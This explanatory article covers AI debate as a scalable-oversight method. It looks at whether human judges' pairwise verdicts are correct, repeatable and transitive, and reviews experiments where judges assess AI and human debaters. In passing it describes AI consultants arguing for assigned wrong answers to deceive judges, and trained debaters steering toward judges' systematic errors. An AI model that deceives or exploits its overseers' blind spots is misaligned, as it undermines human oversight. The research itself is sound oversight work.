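# How consistently human judges rank contested arguments in AI debate

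## How does AI debate use a human judge, and where does a ranking come in?

AI debate is a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, a person (the judge) reads the exchange and picks a winner, and developers train the systems on that choice. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). The method depends on how often the judge is right. For some purposes, it also depends on whether many verdicts form a consistent ranking, so that if argument A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C.

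Methods like debate are needed because of a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chatbots. In RLHF, people score or rank a system's outputs, developers fit a "reward model" that imitates those judgements, and the system learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. This works as long as the raters can tell a good output from a bad one. When they can't, training favours answers that sound true, whether or not they are, as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out. Researchers call the search for a remedy "scalable oversight".

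Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how much people can do unaided. People can demonstrate some tasks. There are others, such as a robot's backflip, that they can't perform but can recognise when done well. In a third group, the output may hide a flaw too subtle for a person to notice. Debate is for this third group, because it gives a second system an incentive to find the flaw and point it out.

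### One debate, from question to reward

The original rules are short:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as "pick whoever said the most useful true thing".
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss.

Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would side with Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, which makes Alaska look better. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has nothing to add, the judge picks Bob as the winner, and Bali is the answer.

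The judge in this example never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's mild summers, because a transcript follows only one line of argument from a large tree of possible ones. The transcript can represent the whole tree only if both debaters made their best arguments, so that Alice would have raised a better objection than the passport if there had been one.

Developers then convert the verdict into a number. In the simplest scheme, the winner gains a point and the loser loses one. Training runs have used finer scales. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) rewarded each debater by the margin between the judge's internal scores for the two answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had one debater solve a mathematics problem and the other attack the solution, then sampled the judge eight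 times on the same exchange. If six of the eight votes went to the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Both teams used an AI judge. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues expected from the start that a model trained to predict human verdicts would decide most debates, with people judging only some of them.

### The premise, and the judge in the theory

The proposal depends on the claim that, in a debate, lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, a debater who makes a false statement gives the opponent a winning reply, and the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as empirical. It could hold for some questions and judges but not others.

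They also offer a mathematical analogy, and here the judge is a very particular creature. They replace the person with an algorithm H that reads a statement and returns "true" or "false". H is limited: it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Working alone, H can answer only the class of easy problems known as P. If an AI system supplies a solution x and H merely checks it, the range widens to NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check. With an opponent, Alice wins if there is some x such that H still says yes after every possible reply y from Bob:

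∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debaters who play perfectly settle every problem in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

Counting primes shows how such a weak judge can do this. Alice states how many primes there are below some huge number, and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then gives a count for half of that half, and they repeat this until a single number is left. The judge does some addition and subtraction, then checks whether that number is prime.

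H is limited, but it makes no mistakes within its limits and always gives the same answer to the same input. People sometimes make mistakes and answer inconsistently. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) models the judge more realistically, as someone who gives each possible answer with some probability. Repeated asking can average out random errors but not systematic ones, and trained debaters might steer towards the questions where systematic errors occur. Irving's partial solution assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions and lets Bob overrule the judge on that fraction. Alice can then win only with an argument that still holds after Bob has done so. Irving leaves open which questions the fraction is measured over. This matters because a judge who is rarely wrong on everyday questions may be wrong far more often on the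 unusual ones that debaters learn to raise.

### Consultancy, and two ways of taking turns

To find out whether the opponent helps, experimenters need a condition without one, so Michael and colleagues introduced *consultancy*. A single AI system (or, in some of their experiments, a single person) argues for one of two answers, and the judge asks questions, then chooses an answer. The experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. They describe the set-up as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which an unreliable expert talks to somebody who can't check its claims. It also resembles ordinary chatbot use, in which one person decides whether to accept one model's answer, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes. But assigning the wrong answer half the time is harsher than ordinary use, and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight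 with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, concede that this probably makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat.

Debates also differ in what each side sees before it writes. In a *simultaneous* debate, both sides write each round knowing only the earlier rounds. In a *sequential* debate, the second side also sees what the first has just written. That may be an advantage, since Alice, who goes first, can't rebut Bob's final statement. Irving and colleagues saw the problem in 2018 and suggested simultaneous turns, two debates with the order swapped, or a handicap like the extra points the second player gets in Go.

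Later experimenters have mostly moved away from the strict turn-taking of the original. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran simultaneous debates. Michael and colleagues used simultaneous openings followed by alternating turns. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose the simultaneous format because earlier evidence suggested that sequential debate can bias the judge towards the second speaker. Simultaneous debate removes the advantage of replying last, but one side still has to appear first on the page.

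### When one verdict is enough

In all these formats, the judge of a debate between two answers makes a single choice. The judge doesn't need to rank the arguments, and a ranking that matches the verdict always exists, with the winner first and the loser second. Choices can form a circle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, only when there are at least three items.

Most of the human experiments are designed so that the judge only has to choose between two answers, without ranking arguments. Several use QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long passages, with four answer options each. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both cut the four options to two, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. Training doesn't need a ranking either if a debater's reward is the judge's vote on that debate, because nobody has to compare the winning argument with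 arguments from other debates.

### When an ordering is needed

When the vacation question allows many destinations, Irving and colleagues note that a two-round debate finds the best one if the judge can rank pairs of destinations. If Alice opens with anything less than the best, Bob names something better and wins, so her only winning move is the best destination. This works only if a best destination exists. If the judge prefers Bali to Alaska, Hawaii to Bali, and Alaska to Hawaii, Bob has a winning reply to every opening, and the debate's answer depends on which destination Alice names first.

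The same issue arises with reward models, which usually give each output a single score. No scores can satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), so if a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, any scores the model assigns will contradict at least one of those verdicts. A model that predicts the winner of each debate from the full transcript avoids this problem because it doesn't have to score each argument separately.

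Researchers also need an ordering when they rate debaters. Khan and colleagues wanted to measure how persuasive a debater is without knowing which answers are true. They began with the win rate, the share of questions on which the judge picks that debater's answer, averaged over both assignments of the two answers so that nobody profits from having the easier side. From the win rates they derived Elo ratings, the system familiar from chess. Each debater gets one number E, and the predicted win rate of debater 1 against debater 2 is

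1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

A lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of the time. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, each gap is about 147 points, so the formula predicts that A will beat C about 84% of the time. If C in fact beats A 70% of the time, the formula fits best when all three have the same rating, and it then predicts 50% for every match-up even though each one is lopsided.

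Khan and colleagues also assumed an ordering when they chose which matches to play. They used a Swiss-style tournament, which produces a ranking without playing every pairing. Each of the 20 debaters played four matches instead of the nineteen needed to meet every rival, and the ratings were left to predict the other results. An AI judge decided the matches, and the tournament ranked debaters by their average performance over many questions. The debaters could therefore form a consistent ranking even if many of the individual arguments did not.

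### Correct, repeatable, orderable

It is easy to run together three properties that a set of verdicts may have. They can be correct, in that the judge picks the true answer or the stronger argument. They can be repeatable, so that the same judge on another day, or a different judge, would decide the same way on the same material. And they can be orderable, which means that one ranking from weakest to strongest reproduces them all. (How to test for that when judges sometimes slip takes some formal care.)

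Suppose three judges compare arguments A, B and C in pairs, where A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C. Dana always prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. These verdicts are perfectly repeatable and right on two pairs out of three, but no ranking fits them. Eli always picks the longer argument, and C is the longest and A the shortest. Eli's verdicts are repeatable and fit a ranking exactly, but all of them are wrong. Farah picks the stronger argument 80% of the time, with random slips. Farah is the most accurate of the three, yet two of Farah's verdicts on the same pair will match only 68% of the time, and the slips will make Farah's preferences look circular in 16% of passes through the three pairs.

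Only perfect accuracy would settle all three matters at once, and then only if "stronger" is itself an ordering.

Debate experiments with human judges mostly measure correctness. Khan and colleagues trained 30 judges and kept 21, choosing them for their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations to avoid selecting for accuracy. But their judges saw each story only once, as did those of Michael and colleagues, so no judge compared the same argument with two different rivals. Carro and colleagues gave each participant a single debate, which prevents one debate from influencing the next but also makes it impossible to check whether a person's verdicts are consistent with each other.

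*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) was an early call to study judges in their own right. Irving and Askell suspected that debate improves on judges above some threshold of ability and amplifies the biases of those below it, but they did not know which side of the threshold people fall on. Language models of the time could not hold a real debate, so Irving and Askell proposed using human debaters, on questions where the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not.

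They put seven questions to social scientists. How good are untrained people at judging? Can anyone tell good judges from bad, preferably without knowing the right answers? Does skill in one subject carry over to another? Does training help? Which kinds of question do people answer well? Which restrictions on debaters make judging easier? Do teams judge better than individuals? One suggested way to find good judges is to compare their verdicts with those of other judges. The list does not include whether a single judge's verdicts fit into one ordering.

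## What would make a set of verdicts a consistent ordering, and how can that be tested?

When a judge compares a set of arguments in pairs, a single ranking can reproduce all of the verdicts if they are complete and transitive. Verdicts are *complete* if every pair has a winner, and *transitive* if A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. An experimenter can ensure completeness by requiring the judge to choose a winner for every pair ("forced choice"), although a judge who finds two arguments equally good then has to guess. Instructions can't ensure transitivity, because it depends on which arguments the judge picks.

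Three arguments make three pairs, so there are eight possible sets of verdicts. Six of them fit a ranking. In the other two, each argument wins once and the verdicts form a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, or the reverse. Statisticians call this a *circular triad*.

A complete set of verdicts fits a ranking if and only if it has no circular triads, as Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2026) note in *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments*. Bigger sets can contain longer cycles, but then they also contain a circular triad. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a circular triad. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. The same step shortens any longer cycle until a circular triad is found.

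### Counting circular triads

In 1940 Kendall and Babington Smith proposed the number of circular triads as a measure of how far a judge's verdicts are from a ranking. The count requires only the number of wins for each argument. In a triad that fits a ranking, exactly one argument beats the other two. An argument with aᵢ wins does this in C(aᵢ, 2) triads, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Subtracting these from the total number of triads leaves the circular ones:

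d = C(n, 3) − Σ C(aᵢ, 2)

The largest possible value of d is (n³ − n)/24 when n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 when n is even. Kendall and Babington Smith's *coefficient of consistence* is

ζ = 1 − d/d_max,

which is 1 when the verdicts fit a ranking and 0 when they are as circular as possible.

For example, five arguments, A to E, make ten pairs and ten triads. If the judge prefers each argument to all the later ones, the wins are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Then Σ C(aᵢ, 2) = 6 + 3 + 1 = 10, so d = 0 and ζ = 1. If the judge instead picks E over A and the other nine verdicts stay the same, the wins become 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, the sum falls to 7, and d = 3. Since d_max is 5, ζ drops to 0.4. The three circular triads are A–B–E, A–C–E and A–D–E.

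How much consistency is lost depends on which verdict changes. If the judge had picked C over A instead, there would be one circular triad and ζ would be 0.8. Picking B over A would change the ranking without creating any circular triads. Consistency is lowest when each of the five arguments wins twice, which Harris and McShane (2024) list in *Counting Tournaments with a Specified Number of Circular Triads* as the case with five circular triads, the maximum possible.

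In large sets, the number of cycles can far exceed the number of verdicts that are out of place. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives two sets of verdicts on 102 items, either of which would become a perfect ranking if one verdict were reversed. One set contains a single cycle and the other contains 100. Finding no cycles therefore shows that a ranking fits the verdicts, but when there are cycles, their number is a poor guide to how many verdicts are out of place.

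Kendall and Babington Smith's own example has this problem. A dog chose between six foods, two at a time. The University of Tübingen reproduces the data in its statistical software documentation. Five of the twenty triads were circular, so ζ = 0.375. Four of those five included the dog's odd choice of apple over meat. If the dog had chosen meat, ζ would have been 0.875.

Coin flips would also give five circular triads on average, because two of the eight equally likely results for each triad are circular. The average share of circular triads is a quarter for any number of arguments, but the average ζ falls as the number grows. A formula in *Can LLMs Rank?*, by Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), implies that coin flips give an average ζ of 0.75 for three arguments, 0.5 for five and 0.19 for fifteen. A judge with ζ = 0.5 is therefore no more consistent than chance on five arguments but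 well above chance on fifteen.

A judge with a high ζ may still produce a different ranking on another run. Pokharel and colleagues had three AI judges decide, pair by pair, which homeless households or emergency patients should have priority. Llama's verdicts had the highest ζ, but Qwen's rankings changed least from one run to the next.

### From verdicts to probabilities

Human judges slip, so a strict test of transitivity will fail almost anyone who makes enough comparisons. The usual response is to work with probabilities. Write p(AB) for the probability that the judge picks A over B. Suppose that p(AB) and p(BC) are both at least one half. *Stochastic transitivity* then has three versions, which *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) defines as follows:

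- **Weak:** p(AC) is at least one half.
- **Moderate:** p(AC) is greater than the smaller of p(AB) and p(BC), or all three are equal.
- **Strong:** p(AC) is at least as large as the larger of p(AB) and p(BC).

If argument A beats B with probability 0.7 and B beats C with probability 0.8, weak stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C with probability at least 0.5, the moderate version more than 0.7, and the strong version at least 0.8. The weak version is enough to rank the arguments so that each beats those below it at least half the time, but it puts few limits on the probabilities themselves. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that a whole table of win probabilities can be usefully estimated under the strong version, but not under the moderate or weak one.

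The *Bradley–Terry model* goes further and gives each argument a score s. The probability of a win depends only on the difference:

p(AB) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Elo ratings, which Khan and colleagues used for debaters, are the Bradley-Terry model on another scale. Under this model the odds multiply, so odds of 7 to 3 for A over B and 4 to 1 for B over C imply odds of 28 to 3 for A over C, or a probability of about 0.90. The model therefore satisfies strong stochastic transitivity and also determines p(AC) exactly from p(AB) and p(BC).

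Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, so comparisons alone can't show whether all the arguments are good or all are bad. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) explains this for preferences in general. Fitted scores can also rank two items in the opposite order from their direct comparison. Cattelan fits a close relative of the Bradley–Terry model to 303 Vienna students' choices between six foreign universities. St. Gallen beat Barcelona by 144 votes to 134, but Barcelona's score was slightly higher (0.333 against 0.325) because the model also uses how each did against the other four. The difference in scores is well within the margin of error.

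Verdicts can fit the Bradley–Terry model poorly without forming a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with probability 0.7. These results give the ranking A, B, C, but they don't fit the model, which predicts from the first two that A beats C with probability of about 0.84. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, test whether the margins between items add up as differences in scores would, and they call any remainder "cyclic", even where a ranking exists.

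### Slips that look like cycles

Suppose the judge's verdicts really do follow one ranking, A over B over C, with p(AB) = p(BC) = 0.7. As before, p(AC) is then about 0.845 under Bradley–Terry. If the judge gives one verdict on each pair, there are two ways for the result to look circular:

- A beats B, B beats C and C beats A: 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.155 ≈ 0.076
- B beats A, C beats B and A beats C: 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.845 ≈ 0.076

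About 15% of such triads look circular although a perfect ordering exists.

A judge who truly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and expresses each preference with probability 0.7, produces a circular triad 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³). A single circular triad is therefore only about two and a half times as likely from this judge as from the one with a ranking.

Repeating the comparisons makes it much easier to tell a judge with a ranking from a circular judge. Over 20 comparisons of A and C, the judge with a ranking picks A about 17 times and the circular judge about 6 times.

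### Judges who switch between rankings

A judge can also be inconsistent without making mistakes or having circular preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a student who repeatedly offers his advisor a choice between two of three meeting places: the alumni center (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C). She picks A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each, which violates weak stochastic transitivity. But she always chooses the place nearest to where she is teaching, and she teaches in a different building on each of three days. Her ranking is A, B, C on one day, B, C, A on another and C, A, B on the third. A judge whose standards shift between sessions could produce the same figures.

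There is a limit to what such switching can produce. No ranking can contain all three of "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", because together they form a circle. Each ranking contains at most two of them, so their probabilities add up to at most 2, however the judge mixes rankings:

p(AB) + p(BC) + p(CA) ≤ 2

With forced choice, p(CA) = 1 − p(AC), which gives the *triangle inequality*:

p(AB) + p(BC) − p(AC) ≤ 1

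The advisor's figures only just satisfy the inequality, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, the maximum allowed. A second advisor in the story picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. These choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but violate the inequality, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. Someone who only switched between rankings would have to pick A over C at least 80% of the time.

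The triangle inequality follows from the moderate and strong versions of stochastic transitivity. A technical companion paper, *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), explains that it neither implies the weak version nor follows from it. For up to five items, if every triangle inequality holds, some mixture of rankings can produce the probabilities. There are 20 such inequalities for five items, but the full list of conditions grows to 910 for six items and 87,472 for seven, so experimenters have good reason to keep their sets small.

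The table compares four imaginary judges.

| Judge | p(AB) | p(BC) | p(AC) | Circular triads, one verdict per pair | Weak stochastic transitivity | p(AB) + p(BC) − p(AC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking, with slips | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.845 | 15% | holds | 0.555 |
| Coin flips | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25% | holds | 0.50 |
| Switches equally between ABC, BCA and CAB | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 33% | fails | 1.00 |
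| Circular preference, with slips | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 37% | fails | 1.10 |

The 33% assumes that the switching judge draws a new ranking for each comparison. Rubinstein and Segal (2012), in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, prove that no such mixture of rankings can produce a higher rate. A judge who produces more circular triads than coin flips would therefore doesn't necessarily have a circular preference. Circles that run mostly in one direction don't prove a circular preference either, though some researchers on choice have taken them as evidence of one. The switching judge has no circular preference, yet produces one circle with probability 8/27 and its reverse with probability 1/27.

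Regenwetter and colleagues asked 18 students to choose repeatedly between gambles and collected 200 triads per student for each of three sets of gambles. One student produced 55 circular triads in one set, slightly more than the 50 that coin flips would give on average, but the choices were still compatible with a mixture of rankings.

Passing the test is only modest evidence of an ordering, since a judge who decides every comparison by coin toss also passes. Failing doesn't rule one out, because the inequality doesn't allow for mistakes. The 90/90/70 advisor might have the fixed ranking A, B, C and mistakenly go against it in 10% of the choices between A and B and between B and C, but in 30% of those between A and C.

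Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, raises the more basic objection that the three probabilities don't contain enough information to show whether a judge's choices are consistent. Suppose a judge goes through all three pairs 100 times. In one of Birnbaum's examples, the judge follows the ranking A, B, C in 33 passes, C, A, B in 33 and B, C, A in 34. In another, all 100 passes are circular, 66 in one direction and 34 in the other. The two judges have almost identical win rates, and both satisfy the triangle inequality, even though only the second judge's choices are ever circular.

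Birnbaum proposes analysing each pass as a whole and measuring slips separately, by showing every pair twice within a pass. If the judge's real preference stays fixed during the pass and the judge slips with probability e, the two verdicts on a pair will differ with probability 2e(1 − e). For example, if they differ 32% of the time, the slip rate is 20%. The researcher can then check whether slips at that rate explain the circular passes.

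Birnbaum shows the difference with invented data from 200 passes. In 71 of them, the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The win rates satisfy the triangle inequality, but the best explanation that allows only rankings and slips fits the passes badly, even with a slip rate of 50% on one pair. A judge who has the circular preference in about two thirds of the passes and slips about 20% of the time would produce almost exactly this pattern.

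Regenwetter and colleagues' method assumes that each verdict is a fresh draw from the judge's possible rankings, while Birnbaum's assumes that preferences stay fixed within a pass. Birnbaum's assumption seems more natural for arguments, because someone who finds an argument convincing will probably still find it convincing a few minutes later.

### What an experiment needs

The same person has to judge every pair in a triad, which rules out designs like Carro and colleagues', in which each participant gives one verdict. If one participant in such a design picks A over B, another picks B over C and a third picks C over A, all three may still have consistent rankings, because pooling different people's verdicts can itself create a cycle.

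Pooling verdicts can also hide cycles. If half the participants prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the other half have the opposite preferences, every pair will split 50–50. The three arguments will look equally strong, although every participant's preferences are circular. Recruiting more people doesn't help, because each person judges only one pair.

A judge's verdicts can be tested for consistency only if some of the compared pairs form a loop. If a judge compares only A with B, B with C and C with D, some ranking will fit any verdicts the judge gives. Singh and Davidov prove the corresponding result for their tests, which can't detect inconsistency when the compared pairs contain no loop. Leaving pairs out at random also removes many loops. If a judge sees each pair with probability one half, all three pairs of a given triad appear only one time in eight.

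Even a complete triad doesn't always test transitivity. If B has beaten both A and C, the verdict on A and C can't create a cycle. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences between long answers, classes such cases as "not testable" when checking AI judges for cycles. Excluding untestable triads raises the rate of circular triads expected by chance. If verdicts were coin flips, a quarter of all triads would be circular. If researchers looked at the A–B and B–C verdicts first and dropped every triad in which B won both or lost both, half of the remaining triads would be circular.

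Judges also have to see each pair many times. In Regenwetter and colleagues' experiment, each student compared every pair of gambles 20 times and made 818 choices in all. The researchers mixed in decoy gambles to make earlier answers harder to remember, and they never showed the same pair twice within five trials of the same set. They recommend that future studies let people report no preference, since forced guesses between nearly equal options can create artificial cycles.

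The number of repeats needed depends on what the experimenter wants to show. Most tests assume transitivity and look for evidence against it, so finding none may only reflect a lack of data. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) instead assumes that weak stochastic transitivity fails and looks for evidence that it holds. The test compares how well the data fit the observed win rates with how well they fit the closest set of probabilities that violates transitivity. A statistic above about 4.23 supports transitivity at the 5% significance level.

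Suppose a judge prefers A to B by 14 verdicts to 6, B to C by 14 to 6, and A to C by 17 to 3. Toyoda's formula gives about 6.6, which is above the test's threshold. One verdict per pair can never give more than about 1.4, even if the verdicts fit a ranking perfectly. Toyoda's simulations used between 100 and 900 comparisons per pair, so the threshold is approximate for 20 verdicts per pair. With more than three arguments, the statistic depends on the least clear-cut triad, because every triad has to pass.

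Finally, the experimenter has to balance the order of presentation. A judge who favours whatever comes first will produce a circular triad if A comes before B, B before C and C before A. Each argument in a pair should therefore come first half the time. The sequence of pairs matters too. Rubinstein and Segal study a chooser who carries over the latest impression of an option from one comparison to the next. When each option can make only two different impressions, the best sequence of pairs keeps the chance of a cycle to at most 1 in 16, whereas an unfavourable sequence can raise it to 1 in 4. Shuffling the pairs separately for each pass prevents one sequence from shaping all the results.

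A judge who compares every pair of arguments 20 times must give 60 verdicts for three arguments and 200 for five. That is manageable with gambles, which take seconds to compare, but much harder with full debates, which take far longer to read and are easier to remember. Short arguments shown in pairs are more practical for such a test.

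## How often do judges reach the right verdict, and how often do they agree?

People who judge full debates pick the right side about 58% to 88% of the time, depending on the experiment. Researchers know much less about how often two judges of the same debate agree, because several of the experiments used only one judge per debate.

### Debates about a hidden story

In the first two experiments, which Parrish and colleagues published in 2022, arguments did not make judges more accurate, according to Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work. Judges answered hard reading-comprehension questions from QuALITY after one turn of argument in one experiment and two in the other. They could skim the story under a time limit, so the debaters' advantage in knowledge was small.

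Michael and colleagues allowed longer debates and hid the story from the judge altogether. The debaters had read it and could quote up to 250 characters per turn, and the software highlighted genuine quotations so that the judge could trust them. Nineteen people served as debaters and judges, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team. In some sessions GPT-4 did the arguing. The judge gave a probability for each answer after every round and decided when to stop. The score was

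log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who stops at once with 50% scores −1. A judge who asks for two more rounds and ends at 90% scores about −0.25 if right and −3.4 if wrong. Under this rule, judges do best on average by stating the probability they actually believe.

With human debaters, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04). The researchers estimated that judges could reach at most about 92.5%, because the debaters, who knew the stories, thought some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. With GPT-4, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, too close to tell apart. GPT-4 consultants were bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when the consultant defended the wrong answer and 74% when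 it defended the right one. Human consultants defending the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. An opponent seems to help judges most when a consultant arguing alone would lie convincingly.

Khan and colleagues also hid the story from judges but used only AI debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a preference model picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. After five weeks of practice, 21 judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Judges were no more accurate in debates where they could ask questions between rounds.

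Differences between the debaters probably explain much of the gap between the two results for AI debate. In Michael and colleagues' study, 35% of the text that GPT-4 debaters quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters. Khan and colleagues used a newer model and kept only its most persuasive attempts.

Both experiments gave debate favourable conditions. The story contains the answer, and genuine quotations can settle many disputes. Khan and colleagues warn that without such quotations, a dishonest debater could invent another version of the story and the judge could not tell. Judges also rarely started with an opinion. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' sessions, the judge's opening probability was between 45% and 55%.

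### Debates on claims people already have views about

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people had made up their minds. One was that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less effectively than surgical masks. Experts had already checked each claim against scientific articles, so judges' verdicts could be scored as right or wrong.

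The researchers surveyed 650 people and chose 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. Each judge gave a verdict on a claim, went through three rounds with one or two GPT-4o advisers, and then gave a second verdict. Judges could question the advisers, who could cite real web pages, including misinformation. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

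After a debate 70.1% of verdicts were right, compared with 60.0% after a consultancy. The results for the two groups were:

| Judges | Consultancy: before → after | Debate: before → after | Debate's final lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% | 4.7 points |

The improvements in accuracy that Rahman and colleagues report, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical judges, measure how much more accurate judges were after debate than after consultancy. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The leads over consultancy differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct first answer, mainstream judges kept it only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptical judges. The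 4.7-point lead isn't statistically significant (p = 0.2), and neither is the difference between the groups (p = 0.13), so the experiment is weak evidence that debate helps one group more than the other.

The comparison has another weakness. All the judges did the consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of the 68 for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. Their first answers were right only slightly more often than in the consultancies (63.2% against 61.4%), so they didn't know much more about the claims, but they may have been better at following an argument.

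The published version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judges on climate claims and reports that debate led by 4 to 10 points across the two topics. The lead was 10 points on COVID-19, so it was presumably about 4 on climate. The accuracy of Carro and colleagues' judges, about half of whom started with a false belief about the topic, rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate.

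Judges did better on the hidden stories (84% and 88% with the strongest debaters) than on these public topics (58% to 70%). The story debates also had verified quotations, whereas a COVID-19 judge who saw two conflicting sources could not check either, so the gap can't be attributed to prior opinions alone.

### How sure the judges were, and how much they differed

Judges' confidence partly indicates which verdicts are correct. Michael and colleagues grouped verdicts by stated confidence and found that the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 11 percentage points in human debates and 17 in human consultancies. Judges who were at least 95% sure were overconfident, as they were right 88% of the time.

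Khan and colleagues' judges were, if anything, too cautious. When the researchers dropped every debate verdict with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions, and accuracy on those was 94%. Overall accuracy was 88%, so the judges must have been right on about 77% of the dropped verdicts, which is much better than guessing.

On COVID-19, the judges' confidence was a much poorer guide to whether they were right. Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's confidence and the outcome (1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Debate improved the judges' score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. Their confidence therefore scored slightly better than a constant 50% after a debate and worse than that after a consultancy.

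Judges also differ in skill, though perhaps less than it first appears. Michael and colleagues report that their two best judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them. If they judged 18 each, a judge who is right 84% of the time would have a perfect record about 4% of the time, so one or two such records among 19 people wouldn't be surprising. In the researchers' statistical model, a judge one standard deviation below average is right in about 79% of human debates, and a judge one standard deviation above average in about 90%. For consultancies with GPT-4, the same range is 52% to 97%. That estimate comes from only 76 sessions, but it suggests that catching a lone AI system in a lie depends heavily on who questions it.

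### From accuracy to agreement

Birnbaum's calculation for one judge who sees the same pair twice also works for two judges who read the same debate. If each is right with probability q on every debate and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)².

This gives 82% agreement when q is 0.9, 62.5% when it is 0.75, and 52% when it is 0.6. Two people flipping coins agree 50% of the time, so judges who are right 60% of the time agree with each other only slightly more often than if they were guessing, even though their verdicts are clearly more accurate than chance.

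Real judges' mistakes needn't be independent, but accuracy still limits how often they can disagree. With two possible answers, two judges disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. If each is wrong on 10% of debates, they can disagree on at most 20%. Two judges who each have accuracy q above one half agree on at least a fraction 2q − 1 of debates. Accuracy doesn't set an upper limit on agreement, because two equally accurate judges who make the same mistakes always agree.

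| Experiment | Accuracy | Lowest possible agreement | Agreement if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, debate | 88% | 76% | 79% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debate | 84% | 68% | 73% |
| Khan and colleagues, consultancy | 78% | 56% | 66% |
| Michael and colleagues, human consultancy | 74% | 48% | 62% |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 70% | 40% | 58% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 60% | 20% | 52% |

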